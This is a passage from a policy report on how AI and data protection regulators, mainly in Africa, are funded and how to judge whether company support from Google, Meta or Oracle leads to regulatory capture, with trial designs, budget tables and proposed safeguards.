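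German support led to the strategy, but it gives nobody the power to inspect a system. Neither the strategy nor the 2023 bill appears to have produced an AI regulator with its own staff and budget. Dubey and colleagues do not say what the Kenyan consultations or the strategy cost, so nobody can compare that sum with the cost of two testers at the commissioner's office.

It may be too soon to expect more, since the strategy is less than two years old. But a regulator with powers over the government as well as companies would already have work to do. Kenya is one of 35 countries where Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that the government had used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights, the rule of law or democracy. Three more of FAIR Forward's seven partner countries, Ghana, India and Uganda, are also listed. The researchers warn that such uses are easier to document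 in open countries, so the listed governments do not necessarily behave worse than others.

### How to measure whether support works

No published study seems to have measured whether support for an AI regulator leads it to resolve more complaints, test more systems or enforce more decisions than it otherwise would. A funder could find out by introducing its support in stages.

Suppose 24 regulators each want two testers for two years and a lawyer to secure access to companies' systems, but the funder can pay for only 12 regulators at a time. The funder could draw lots to decide who goes first. Researchers would collect the same information from all 24 before the support began and again two years later, when the other 12 were about to receive theirs. They would count the complaints resolved, systems tested and orders that companies obeyed, and check how many trained staff were still in their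 jobs.

Researchers could also send every regulator the same invented complaint about an automated loan refusal. The head of each office would agree to this in advance, but the case officers would not know which complaint was invented. The researchers could then compare how long each office took to reply and whether it asked the right questions. This would be fairer than comparing fines, because some countries have more lenders or stricter laws than others.

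The main weakness is the small number of regulators. Suppose 8 of the 12 supported regulators enforced a decision within two years, compared with 4 of the other 12. If the support made no difference, the lottery alone would produce a gap at least that large about 22 times in 100. If the counts were 9 and 3, it would do so about 4 times in 100. A trial of this size could therefore detect only very large effects on a yes-or-no result. Researchers could learn more by pairing similar regulators before the lottery and measuring how well each handles individual complaints.

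The Global Index on Responsible AI is a cheaper but weaker alternative. Its country data are open, and its next edition will cover October 2025 to September 2027. If donors published which regulators they had supported, when and with how much money, researchers could compare changes in those countries with changes elsewhere. Donors tend to choose governments that are already keen, so the comparison would probably make aid look more effective than it is. The index records whether an oversight body exists, but not how well it handles a case. To help measure that, a few donors could ask the regulators they support to start counting complaints, tests and enforced orders now, because baseline figures will be hard to reconstruct later.

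## Company money and its influence on regulators

Technology companies now train officials, give governments software and pay for policy advice in many countries where AI regulation is just starting. A regulator that receives this kind of support could resolve more complaints and still be lenient with the company that paid for it. Counting resolved cases would not reveal this, because a lenient decision looks much like any other.

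### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One favourable rule can be worth millions to a company, while each member of the public loses too little to fight over it. Companies also have information, money and jobs that regulators and politicians want.

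A broad definition of capture would make almost any meeting between a company and a regulator suspicious. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They argue that anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry set out to cause the move. Most allegations about AI companies document meetings and money but no change in policy.

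In the same book, James Kwak describes a subtler form, "cultural capture", in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its people, meet them often or think of themselves as similar. Training and friendly advice seem most likely to have this effect. Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because an official persuaded by a good argument would behave the same way.

A large cloud company might supply the model behind a lender's Hausa chatbot and also offer to help the data protection authority that may have to investigate it. The table shows what to look for in such cases.

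| What the company offers | How it could lead to capture | Contact only | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Officials come to see its products as the normal ones | Staff attend, and the authority still opens cases against the company | Trained staff treat the company more gently than similar firms |
| Drafting advice | Its wording enters a rule | The authority publishes its comments alongside everybody else's | A clause that favours the company moves from its draft into the rule, with no reason given |
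| Staff on loan | Its engineer sees complaints or shapes decisions | The engineer explains how models work and sees no files | The authority drops a case on the engineer's advice |
| Free computing or software | The authority cannot work without it | A short trial, with data the authority can move elsewhere | The authority delays an inspection for fear of losing the service |
| Research funding | Researchers avoid or soften awkward findings | Researchers name the funder and publish criticism of it | The funder blocks a result, or funded work consistently reaches kinder conclusions |
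| The prospect of a job | Officials protect a future employer | An official joins the company after a waiting period | Officials favour the companies that later hire them |

Most of the evidence in the last column requires a comparison with how the authority treats other companies. A new regulator with five cases has too few for that comparison, so outsiders may be unable to prove or rule out capture for years.

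### Training for officials

In February 2026 the African Union's executive commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google, whose priorities include infrastructure, skills and "policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks" (African Union, 2026). Charles Njenga Murito, who signed for Google, leads its government affairs and public policy work in sub-Saharan Africa, so his job includes influencing the rules Google has to follow. He also announced training for African officials with Apolitical, which runs online courses for governments, and free access to Google's AI tools Gemini Pro and NotebookLM. The announcement does not put a value on any of this or specify what Google will contribute to policy frameworks.

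Google's *Africa's AI Opportunity* describes support for training 50,000 officials in Ethiopia, again with Apolitical, and a plan to extend the programme across the continent. Capital Ethiopia's *ECA and Google partner to unlock Africa's AI potential* (2025) reported that Google and the UN Economic Commission for Africa were already working together on courses in AI, cybersecurity, robotics and cloud computing for officials and young people. In Kenya, Microsoft and UNDP have backed a centre for digital and AI skills at the government's training school for civil servants.

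Very few of those 50,000 Ethiopian officials can work for a regulator, and general AI courses mostly teach people to use the technology, so the training is more likely to affect what governments buy than how they regulate. TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* argues that training officials on one company's tools also shapes the market. Government contracts often run for three to five years, renewal terms tend to favour the existing supplier, and switching gets more expensive as staff build their work around one system. This is plausible, but the article is commentary and cites no contract that a course influenced. It also acknowledges that better-trained officials might press suppliers harder on liability.

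A regulator could check the syllabus of a company-funded course for signs of the company's influence. If Google paid for a course, for example, it would be reassuring to see officials taught how to demand documents from Google, whereas a course that covered only responsible use would leave out the part of the job that Google has reason to dislike.

### Guidance that Google and Meta commissioned

The clearest case involving regulators is Google's 2025 commission to the Global Center on AI Governance, the research organisation that publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI. According to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), Google commissioned a training toolkit and playbook for African data protection authorities, covering AI accountability, impact assessments and settling disputes. The commission also included model frameworks for regulatory sandboxes and for cooperation between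 countries on data protection. The report's heading for the project also mentions a white paper on cloud policy, and Google sells cloud services.

Meta's public policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye commissioned a report on how governments in the region could align their AI rules.

The Global Center on AI Governance's annual report lists Google and Meta as partners but not as funders. The listed funders are Canadian and British public bodies, the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, Germany's development agency GIZ and a South African government department. A year earlier, the Center had listed Meta as both a partner and a funder. Commissioning normally means paying, so the companies probably did pay, but the report gives no sums and no information on whether either company could comment on drafts or stop publication.

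Google publishes some funding amounts. Nairametrics' *Google unveils AI skilling blueprint for African governments* (2025) reported $2.25 million for work with UN bodies and others on public data sets, and a $7.5 million fund for organisations that teach AI skills. It would be at least as useful to know the cost of a toolkit for the authorities that oversee Google's use of personal data.

*Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* (2026), which Meta commissioned from the Global Center on AI Governance, offers mixed evidence of company influence. Its executive summary recommends "flexible alignment", which would suit a company that operates in dozens of countries, but also a Kenyan start-up that wants to sell in Uganda. The summary also raises cloud concentration and national control of infrastructure, subjects an American technology company might prefer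 to leave out. An online library entry reproduces the summary and part of the introduction without mentioning Meta, so a ministry official who found the report there would not know who had commissioned it.

The main concern here is that company money could influence how policies are drafted. The Network of African Data Protection Authorities has a draft model policy that sets out six legal ways to send personal data across borders, according to MyJoyOnline's *Data Protection boss calls for connected regulators to tackle big tech power* (2026). Google had commissioned frameworks on a related subject. No published evidence connects them to the draft policy, and European data protection law is a simpler explanation for its content, since several of the six routes closely resemble those in that law. If the centre published the frameworks and its contract with Google, anyone could compare the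 wording.

The centre calls itself "rigorous, independent, globally connected", and much of its output supports the claim. Its publicly funded index criticises governments for adopting principles without enforcement, and its Luminate-funded work on technology and justice starts from Africa's history of extraction and inequality. This work is evidence of independence even though the centre also accepts company commissions, but a data protection authority using the playbook would want to know whether Google saw it before publication.

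### Fines and partnerships in Nigeria

Nigeria provides the most detailed record of companies supporting the state that regulates them. *Big Tech’s invisible hand in Nigeria* (2026), published in the South African newspaper Business Day, lists at least 17 publicly documented engagements between large technology companies and Nigerian government institutions since 2024. They include meetings with regulators and the president, grants, training and government AI projects. Nigeria has no lobbying register, so the newspaper compiled the list from public records, and it is probably incomplete.

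| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The competition and consumer regulator fines Meta and WhatsApp $220 million after a 38-month investigation |
| October 2024 | The government announces a 2.8 billion naira Google grant for AI training |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Google meet the Nigeria Data Protection Commission to discuss collaboration |
| Days after news of the meeting | The commission fines Meta $32.8 million |
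| The following months | The commission settles the case, and announces that it has translated the data protection law into local languages "in collaboration with Meta" |
| May 2026 | Another part of government launches GovGuide Nigeria, a service built with Meta's AI that helps people find public services |

The commission welcomed Meta's offer of collaboration and then fined the company $32.8 million within days, which counts against simple capture. The settlement is harder to judge. Regulators everywhere settle cases to avoid years in court, and a company that changes its behaviour quickly may deserve better terms. But helping to translate a law costs very little compared with the fine, and it lets the company work on friendly terms with the office pursuing it.

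Business Day asked the agencies when talks about GovGuide began, who started them and whether the talks overlapped with Meta's cases. It also asked the commission whether the collaboration continued while the case was open. The agencies did not provide answers or records that settled these questions, and Meta did not provide the GovGuide agreement. To show capture, a researcher would need to compare the settlement with those the commission offered to companies it had no joint projects with.

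Google and Microsoft gave partial replies about their training schemes. Google's spokesman cited the company's privacy controls and its registration with the commission, but did not say where data from the public-sector programmes is stored or whether Google can use it to improve its products. Microsoft gave figures for registrations and certificates but did not provide its contracts. It said training "may include Microsoft technologies, where relevant to the curriculum".

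Two Nigerian experts differ slightly on the danger. The lawyer Saidu Lawal Mohammed thinks regulators have a built-in incentive to be lenient with such powerful companies and impose lighter penalties. Ali Sabo, of the Centre for Information Technology and Development, worries more about "soft influence" on how policymakers think about technology. The two Meta fines fit Sabo's account better, since neither was small, though a settlement on generous terms would support Mohammed's.

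### Advice paid for by a technology fortune

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, advises governments in more than 40 countries and often places its staff inside ministries. Its largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software and cloud company Oracle. In 2025 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners reported that the foundation had given or pledged the institute about £257 million since 2021. Former employees told the reporters that the institute had promoted Oracle to governments. The institute replied that it was separate from Oracle and proud of working with the company to help poor countries.

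In one public example of that work, Oracle and the institute provided a cloud system for managing vaccination records to African countries including Ghana and Rwanda in 2021. A health ministry short of money may have welcomed the system, but the arrangement also put public records in the hands of a company whose founder was paying for the ministry's advisers.

This is stronger evidence than attendance at a course, because it involves a very large sum and, if the former employees are right, an intention to sell. But it concerns purchasing more than regulation, and nobody has documented a regulator dropping a case or weakening a rule for Oracle because of the institute's advice. The Oracle example also shows that money can come from a shareholder's private foundation, which a rule against corporate donations could easily fail to cover.

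### What research on industry funding has found

Nobody seems to have measured whether company support changes the decisions of AI regulators. The best evidence on how company funding affects research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 67 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

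The company-funded studies looked no worse on the usual checks of quality. Companies can get better results by comparing their treatment with a weak rival or by not publishing bad results, and neither appears as a mistake in the paper. Similarly, an AI company could fund an accurate test of its chatbot in Swahili and never pay for one in Hausa.

The effect can be much larger when an industry's survival is at stake. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the other 75. The industry may have picked researchers who already agreed with it, but a regulator relying on their reviews would still have been misled.

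Small gifts may also influence decisions. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) studied about 280,000 American doctors who received payments from drug companies, mostly meals costing less than $20. Doctors who accepted a single meal linked to a promoted drug were more likely to prescribe it instead of its alternatives. The odds were 18 per cent higher for a cholesterol drug and more than double for an antidepressant. Sales representatives may have invited doctors who already liked the drug, so the meals may explain only part of the difference. A free course for officials lasts longer than a meal, but officials do not choose between products every day as doctors do.

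Studies disagree on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes regulators more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners approved applications from companies that later hired them over a tenth more often than would otherwise be expected. The examiners were also lenient towards other possible employers, and the resulting patents were of lower quality. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), who followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that those who left for law firms that defend clients against the commission had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, possibly because winning cases impresses future employers.

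A patent examiner decides many applications alone and rarely hears from anyone harmed by an approval, whereas a lawyer's cases take place in public. An AI regulator that closes complaints in private would be more like the patent office. Both studies are American, and company salaries probably attract staff more strongly where the regulator's pay is low.

### Cheap services in exchange for markets

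UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed making company support part of the international system. Under the UN plan of July 2025, companies would offer services at cost or at a discount in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". A matching service would connect computing credits and training programmes with countries that wanted them. Countries would have to request the help, and it would have to fit their national AI strategies and shared commitments. But the plan does not exclude regulators from receiving the help or prevent companies from helping to write those strategies.

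The exchange at least makes clear what companies want. Poorer countries may also get a better price by negotiating together than a single ministry could. Problems begin when the low prices end.

Suppose free cloud services save a data protection authority $50,000 a year for three years, and moving its records and testing tools elsewhere would then cost $120,000. If the company charges $50,000 a year after that and a rival charges $35,000, the authority would need eight years to recover the cost of moving, so it would probably stay with the more expensive supplier. These numbers are invented, but a regulator could do the same calculation with its own before accepting free services. The authority would also hesitate to investigate a supplier that held its case files.

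McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, criticises the UN for asking a few firms to help spread AI even though its own scientific panel on AI warns that those firms and a few countries control computing, data and talent. A Global Fund for AI that relied on the firms' models, credits and engineers would give countries more access without changing who has control. Even a locally owned data centre may depend on American chips, cloud software and models.

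McNeil is right that access and control are different goals, but the argument is less useful for deciding what a regulator should do next year, because a country without its own computing can't test anything while it waits for the market to change. Freely downloadable models and credits that work with several suppliers would reduce the dependence, and the UN could make both a requirement of its matching service.

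### The scientific panel's own donors

The UN's scientific panel is supposed to give all countries advice they can trust, including those whose regulators have no researchers. Its preliminary report of July 2026 names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created from the eBay fortune. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's report does not state the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support was in kind. The report also contains no declarations of interests for the panel's 40 members.

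They stress that this is not evidence of capture, and none of the four donors is an AI company. The declarations matter more for company influence, because AI experts often receive research grants from the industry, consult for it or own shares in it. The panel also relies heavily on tests and forecasts from AI developers and organisations close to them, though it warns that developers too often assess their own systems. A company could therefore influence the panel's view of AI without giving it any money.

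The panel could copy how other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. WHO discloses interests before meetings and with reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects declarations confidentially and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer full, itemised publication, and want a conflicts committee and rules on when members must step aside. Dignum discloses that she served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, which if anything makes her criticism more credible.

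### The case for taking company help

Companies have much of the knowledge that regulators lack. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that about 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021. Only the developer of a closed model can show a regulator its internal tests, the instructions it gave the model or what changed between two versions. An authority that refused all contact with developers would understand the model less well and might write a rule that nobody could follow.

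Company support also reaches places that other donors have neglected. Public funders seldom set aside money for AI regulators, and a toolkit from Google in 2025 may be more useful than a UN grant that might arrive in 2029. Companies can also have decent motives, since clear and competent regulators make it easier for them to plan.

The argument is strongest for information and weakest for money. A regulator needs to see the developer's records, but it does not need the developer to pay for its equipment. Drug companies, for example, hand over their evidence because the law requires it. Regulators can also get some expertise from universities, former employees and independent testers, though not cheaply.

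Companies may ignore a small country's regulator or leave the market rather than meet its demands, so the regulator might have to rely on voluntary cooperation. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's data protection authority, argues that no African country can oversee these companies alone and that regulators should work together. According to MyJoyOnline, he counts 44 African Union members with data protection laws, 38 of which have a working regulator. A joint request for test results from 38 authorities would be much harder to ignore than a request from one, and it would not leave them indebted to the company.

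### Testing the safeguards

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard. A regulator could publish each offer of support, its value and conditions, the dates of meetings and any text the company supplied. In Nigeria, this would have answered most of *Business Day*'s questions. Publishing the text matters most, because software can then trace wording from a company's draft into a rule. In 2019, *USA Today* and its partners did this with almost a million American state bills and found more than 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills by companies and interest groups.

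Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to reveal it. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for the difference. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate. An official who saw a notice that Google had paid for a training manual would still not know which pages to distrust.

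Pooling funds separates the payer from the recipient. The Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, gets roughly half its core money from the government and half from the motor industry, and has an independent board. When industry disputed two major studies linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute funded a reanalysis, which broadly confirmed them in 2000. The companies did not get the result they wanted, probably because half the budget was public and they could not choose the researchers.

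The Global Fund for AI would need similar protection, but its plan does not cap any donor's votes. Pooling also works badly for gifts in kind. If a company donates credits for its own cloud, the regulator ends up using that company's cloud, whichever committee hands out the credits. A pool should therefore accept only cash, or credits that it can exchange between suppliers.

A **ban** on company support is the strictest option. The guidelines to WHO's tobacco treaty advise governments not to accept payments, services or help with drafting laws from tobacco companies. The treaty is based on the idea that the industry's interests and public health cannot be reconciled. AI companies' interests can align with the public's, since a good diagnostic tool helps patients as well as its maker, so a ban on all cooperation with them would be excessive. A ban on gifts to the regulator itself is easier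 to defend. It would still allow companies to train teachers, and it would allow compulsory fees from the whole industry, which no single company could withhold to put pressure on the regulator.

Such a ban would have to cover indirect funding, or a company could pay a research centre to train the regulator. It would also have to cover foundations that a company's major shareholders control, such as Ellison's. The poorest authorities might lose their only training, so other donors would need to replace it before the ban began.

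**Recusal**, in which officials step aside from cases where they have an interest, works well for conflicts arising from jobs and personal ties. For example, an official negotiating for a job with a company should not decide its case. Recusal works better in a large agency than a small one. If six of an authority's ten staff had taken a company's course and had to step aside, the remaining four might not include anyone who could test a chatbot. Recusal also can't solve dependence on a company's software, because the whole office would be using it.

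The authority with the Hausa complaint could sensibly demand the model's test results and version history under its legal powers, and let the company's engineers explain them at a meeting with published minutes. It would run its own tests on computing that another funder paid for, and decline the engineer on loan and the free cloud account. It could send staff on the company's course if the materials were public and no test or certificate was tied to one product. It should keep at least one of its testers off the course, so that someone who had not attended could take the case.

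## Who pays the regulator when the grant ends

A data protection authority that turns down a cloud company's free software may take a foundation's grant instead. Suppose a three-year grant pays for two Hausa-language testers, their software and a supplement to three lawyers' salaries. If the finance ministry hasn't budgeted for the testers when the grant ends, they leave, possibly in the middle of a case.

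### What goes first

People on donor-funded contracts start looking for other jobs well before their contracts end, so the authority can lose its testers while it still has money to pay them. Lapsed software licences can be harder to notice. South Africa's justice department let its antivirus and intrusion detection licences expire in 2020, and hackers got into its systems the following year. In 2023 the country's Information Regulator fined the department R5 million for ignoring an order to renew them. A small regulator could also let its licences run out once a donor stops paying for them.

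A salary supplement is money that a donor adds to an official's government pay. When it ends, the official keeps the post but takes a pay cut. In *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* (2007), Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman cite a World Bank agricultural project in Kenya that paid local staff $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when a senior economist in the civil service earned about $250. They found that the quality of the civil service tended to fall where many donors each gave a small share of the aid. They suggest that such donors hire scarce officials away from government because none of them bears all of the resulting harm. The finding is a correlation, so the donors may have been reacting to weak governments.

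Salary supplements can keep people in their jobs while the money lasts. From 2004 Britain and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria helped Malawi raise pay by 52 per cent for health workers in short supply. By 2009, with the donors still paying, the number of professional health staff had risen from 5,453 to 8,369, although Malawi was also training more of them.

Regulators also lose staff even when no grant has ended. Kenya's data protection office lists staff retention as a major risk because companies want the same experts. It has set up a pension scheme and medical cover, and has asked the Treasury to approve car loans and mortgages. A mortgage tied to the job may keep a tester longer than a temporary pay supplement.

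### Four ways to pay

| Source | How it works | Who can cut it off | Whom the regulator depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| National budget | Parliament votes a sum each year and the treasury releases it in parts | The finance minister, parliament, or the ministry that passes the money on | The government, whose own systems it should inspect |
| Fees | Companies pay to register or to get a licence | Whoever sets the fee and approves the spending | Thousands of companies registering and renewing |
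| Industry levy | Each company in an industry pays a share of its revenue | The legislature, or a court if the industry sues | The largest companies |
| Regional body | Several countries pay for one team | Any member that stops paying | Neighbouring governments |

Data protection authorities offer the best evidence on these sources because many of them already handle AI cases. Most depend on public money. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* found that, of 36 African countries with a data protection law or draft law, 24 fund the authority from the state budget or a related legislative body, and only 16 have an authority with meaningful structural independence.

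### The national budget

Kenya's data protection office started with KSh 11 million, which The Standard's *Data commissioner laments Sh11m budget* reported as too little to do the job. Four years later, in the year to June 2025, its income was KSh 867 million (about $6.7 million), more than seventy times as much, according to the audited accounts in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*.

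| Income, year to June 2025 | KSh million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 810.3 | 93% |
| Registration fees | 50.0 | 6% |
| Donations, for a data privacy conference | 6.1 | 0.7% |
| Insurance payment for damaged laptops | 0.3 | Almost none |

Donors may have helped in ways that don't appear in the accounts, such as training. Even so, Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, has built a regulator of roughly 100 people mainly with its own money. By January 2026 the regulator had issued 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants*.

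The money comes through the State Department for ICT and the Digital Economy, whose job is to promote the technology that the office regulates. The data commissioner reported that late releases of funds through this department had delayed her spending. The government can also steer the office by choosing what to fund. During the year parliament added KSh 42 million for public awareness, about as much as the office spent on investigations and enforcement, excluding salaries. Awareness work matters because people who don't know their rights don't complain, but it is also the work least likely to annoy a ministry.

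Kenya's data protection office still expects to be short of money. Its plan for 2025 to 2029 costs KSh 12.64 billion and has a funding gap of KSh 3.675 billion, according to Vellum's *Kenya's Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC's 2025–2029 Strategy*. The real gap may be larger, because the plan assumes that the office will find nearly KSh 9 billion over five years, or about KSh 1.8 billion a year, which is twice its latest income.

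South Africa's Information Regulator is about the same size. It has around 100 staff, plans to hire 40 more, and received R136 million for the year from April 2025, up from R111 million, according to Michalsons, a South African law firm. Each country spends about 12 US cents per resident. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026) describes the South African body as one of the best-resourced on the continent but reports that it can't keep skilled staff. According to the technology news site ITWeb, organisations reported 2,374 security breaches to the regulator in 2024/25, and it has too few people to enforce the law. If it took on AI cases without more staff, it would have to drop other work.

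### Fees

Britain's data protection regulator funds most of its data protection work through an annual fee, which since 2025 has ranged from £52 for a very small organisation to £3,763 for a large one. No single company pays enough to have much leverage over the regulator.

Kenya's office collected KSh 55.9 million in registration fees in 2024/25, up from KSh 34.3 million the year before. It registered 6,965 organisations, short of its target of 10,000, and collected an average of about KSh 8,000 ($62) from each. In South Africa, only 2 per cent of private bodies have registered an information officer, according to the Information Regulator's *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025). A registration fee there would therefore reach few of the companies that should pay it.

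Fees also leave the government with more control than they seem to. Kenya's office could spend only KSh 50 million of its fees because its approved budget set that amount, and it carried the rest forward. Companies pay through the government's online platform, which passes the money to the office.

Companies can also pay for their own inspections. Kenya's office accredits private auditors, but it missed its audit target because some companies couldn't afford them. Larger companies could afford them, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

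### A levy on an industry

Many telecoms regulators are funded partly by a levy on operators' revenue, and a very small levy could fund AI oversight in the same way. Kenya's telecoms operators had revenue of KSh 384.4 billion, according to the data protection office's annual report. A levy of 0.016% would raise about KSh 60 million a year, enough to pay for the AI unit described below.

Safaricom, which is partly state-owned, has around two-thirds of Kenya's mobile subscriptions and offers loans by phone, so the AI unit would get much of its levy income from a company it might have to investigate. Parliament can reduce the risk of capture by fixing the levy rate in law, because Safaricom could then lobby to change the levy but couldn't simply stop paying.

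Finance ministries may claim levy income too. Kenya's financial rules require regulatory authorities to hand 90 per cent of any surplus to the Treasury, so a regulator there could save little from a good year to cover a bad one. Trade deals can also rule out a levy, as Malaysia's did for American cloud providers.

### A shared regional body

Five small Caribbean states have shared a telecoms authority, ECTEL, since 2000. It provides technical advice, while each country keeps its own commission and makes its own decisions. An AI testing team could work the same way. If five countries split a KSh 60 million team equally, each would pay KSh 12 million. If one stopped paying, the others would each have to pay KSh 3 million more or cut the team by a fifth.

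That is a smaller shock than losing a sole funder, and no single government could close the team. But African regional organisations often wait years for members' contributions, and the African Medicines Agency, whose treaty was adopted in 2019, did not have a director general until 2025. Data protection is at an earlier stage, and the Southern African Development Community was still consulting on a regional data governance strategy in April 2026, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026).

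### How governments keep regulators weak

A government can capture a regulator more easily than a company can, because it controls the law, the appointments and usually the money. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson (2022), who worked with data protection regulators for the non-profit Internews, point out that many authorities are part of, or funded by, ministries whose compliance they have to check.

The simplest way for a government to prevent enforcement is to pass a law and appoint nobody to enforce it. In 2020, 15 of the 32 African countries with data protection laws had no data protection authority, according to figures cited in *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*. Most African countries with a law now have a working authority, but it can still take a long time after a law passes for the authority to impose a penalty.

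| Country | Law passed | Leadership appointed | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Brazil | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
| South Africa | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Lesotho | 2011 | Still nobody in March 2026 | None |

A regulator that starts out weak can be strengthened later, as Brazil's data protection authority was. Brazil set it up inside the president's office, on the condition that it added nothing to public spending, and staffed it largely with people from other public bodies. The government has since made it a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts. An AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in 2024 would put the agency in charge of coordinating AI oversight.

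Mexico's transparency and data protection institute had constitutional autonomy and a budget of about a billion pesos a year, over $50 million. In March 2023 the president vetoed two new commissioners, and the Senate did not replace them. With only four of seven seats filled and five needed for a quorum, the institute could not issue rulings for nearly five months, until the Supreme Court let the four meet. Congress then abolished it, and in 2025 a ministry took over its work. More money would not have saved the institute, and a donor could not have appointed the fifth commissioner it needed.

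Poor governments underfund nearly everything, so it is hard to prove that one has withheld a regulator's money to protect itself. *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that Nigeria's government has been sued for not funding its data protection authority, and that the authority in Mauritius has complained that a funding cut stopped it from working properly and hiring competent staff. Neither case alone shows that the government was trying to protect itself.

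A better test is whether the regulator's budget falls by more than those of similar bodies, and whether it falls after an unwelcome decision. Neither Kenya nor South Africa appears to have used the budget to punish its regulator. Kenya's transfer to its regulator fell by 5 per cent in 2024/25, but the whole government was cutting spending after protests forced it to withdraw a tax bill. South Africa's regulator gets its money through the justice department's budget. Less than two years after it fined that department, its allocation rose by more than a fifth.

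Governments can also exempt themselves from the law. IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation* reports that Access Now, a digital rights group, named exemptions and lack of independence as the two main obstacles to enforcement in Africa. A bigger budget would not help an AI regulator oversee police or intelligence systems that it can't examine.

Appointment rules give some protection. Kenya's data protection commissioner serves a single six-year term, so she does not have to seek reappointment. The first commissioner was due to leave in late 2026, and allAfrica's *Kenya: PSC Begins Search for New Data Protection Commissioner* (2026) reported in August that the Public Service Commission was looking for a successor. Leaving the post empty for a year would be a warning sign.

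### A five-year budget for an AI unit

Suppose Kenya's office wants a 15-person AI unit. The auditor found that two employees made up about 2 per cent of the office's staff, which implies a workforce of roughly 100. Staff cost KSh 204.8 million, including pensions, or about KSh 2 million ($16,000) each. Fifteen people would therefore cost KSh 30 million a year, and their share of the rent would be about KSh 8 million. Software, computing, access to commercial models, travel and legal costs would add KSh 22 million, a figure invented for this example. The unit would cost KSh 60 million a year in total, or about $465,000.

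The donor pays everything in the first year, and its share then falls by 20 percentage points each year. The last column shows the shortfall if the donor leaves after three years and the government pays only what it had planned to.

| Year | Cost | Donor's planned share | Kenya's planned share | Gap if the donor leaves early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
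| 3 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| 5 | 60 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Total, KSh million | 300 | 180 | 120 | 36 |

A gap of KSh 36 million over two years is small relative to the office's income of KSh 867 million, but it would leave the unit unable to cover its salaries in year 4, let alone any tests. The unit would have KSh 36 million that year, and KSh 28 million after rent. If the government kept its share at KSh 24 million instead of increasing it, the unit could pay eight people but could not run any tests.

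The office would struggle to fill the gap itself. In 2026 it told members of parliament that a KSh 24 million budget shortfall, the same size as the year 4 gap, could delay six regional offices, according to Radio Generation's *Parliament told Sh9.3 billion gap could stall digital superhighway projects*. Fees wouldn't be enough either, because paying for the whole unit would take about 7,500 more registrations a year at the current average fee, on top of the 6,965 the office managed in 2024/25.

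The budget is probably too low, because KSh 2 million is an average that includes junior staff, and people who can test language models earn more. If ten of the fifteen were specialists paid double that, the unit would cost KSh 80 million a year. With Kenya's share unchanged, the year 4 gap would be KSh 44 million. If a donor hired at those rates, the office would have to either keep paying the higher salaries or halve them when the grant ended. The calculation also leaves out inflation and assumes that all fifteen people start on the first day, which is unlikely.

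### Long funding or an early exit

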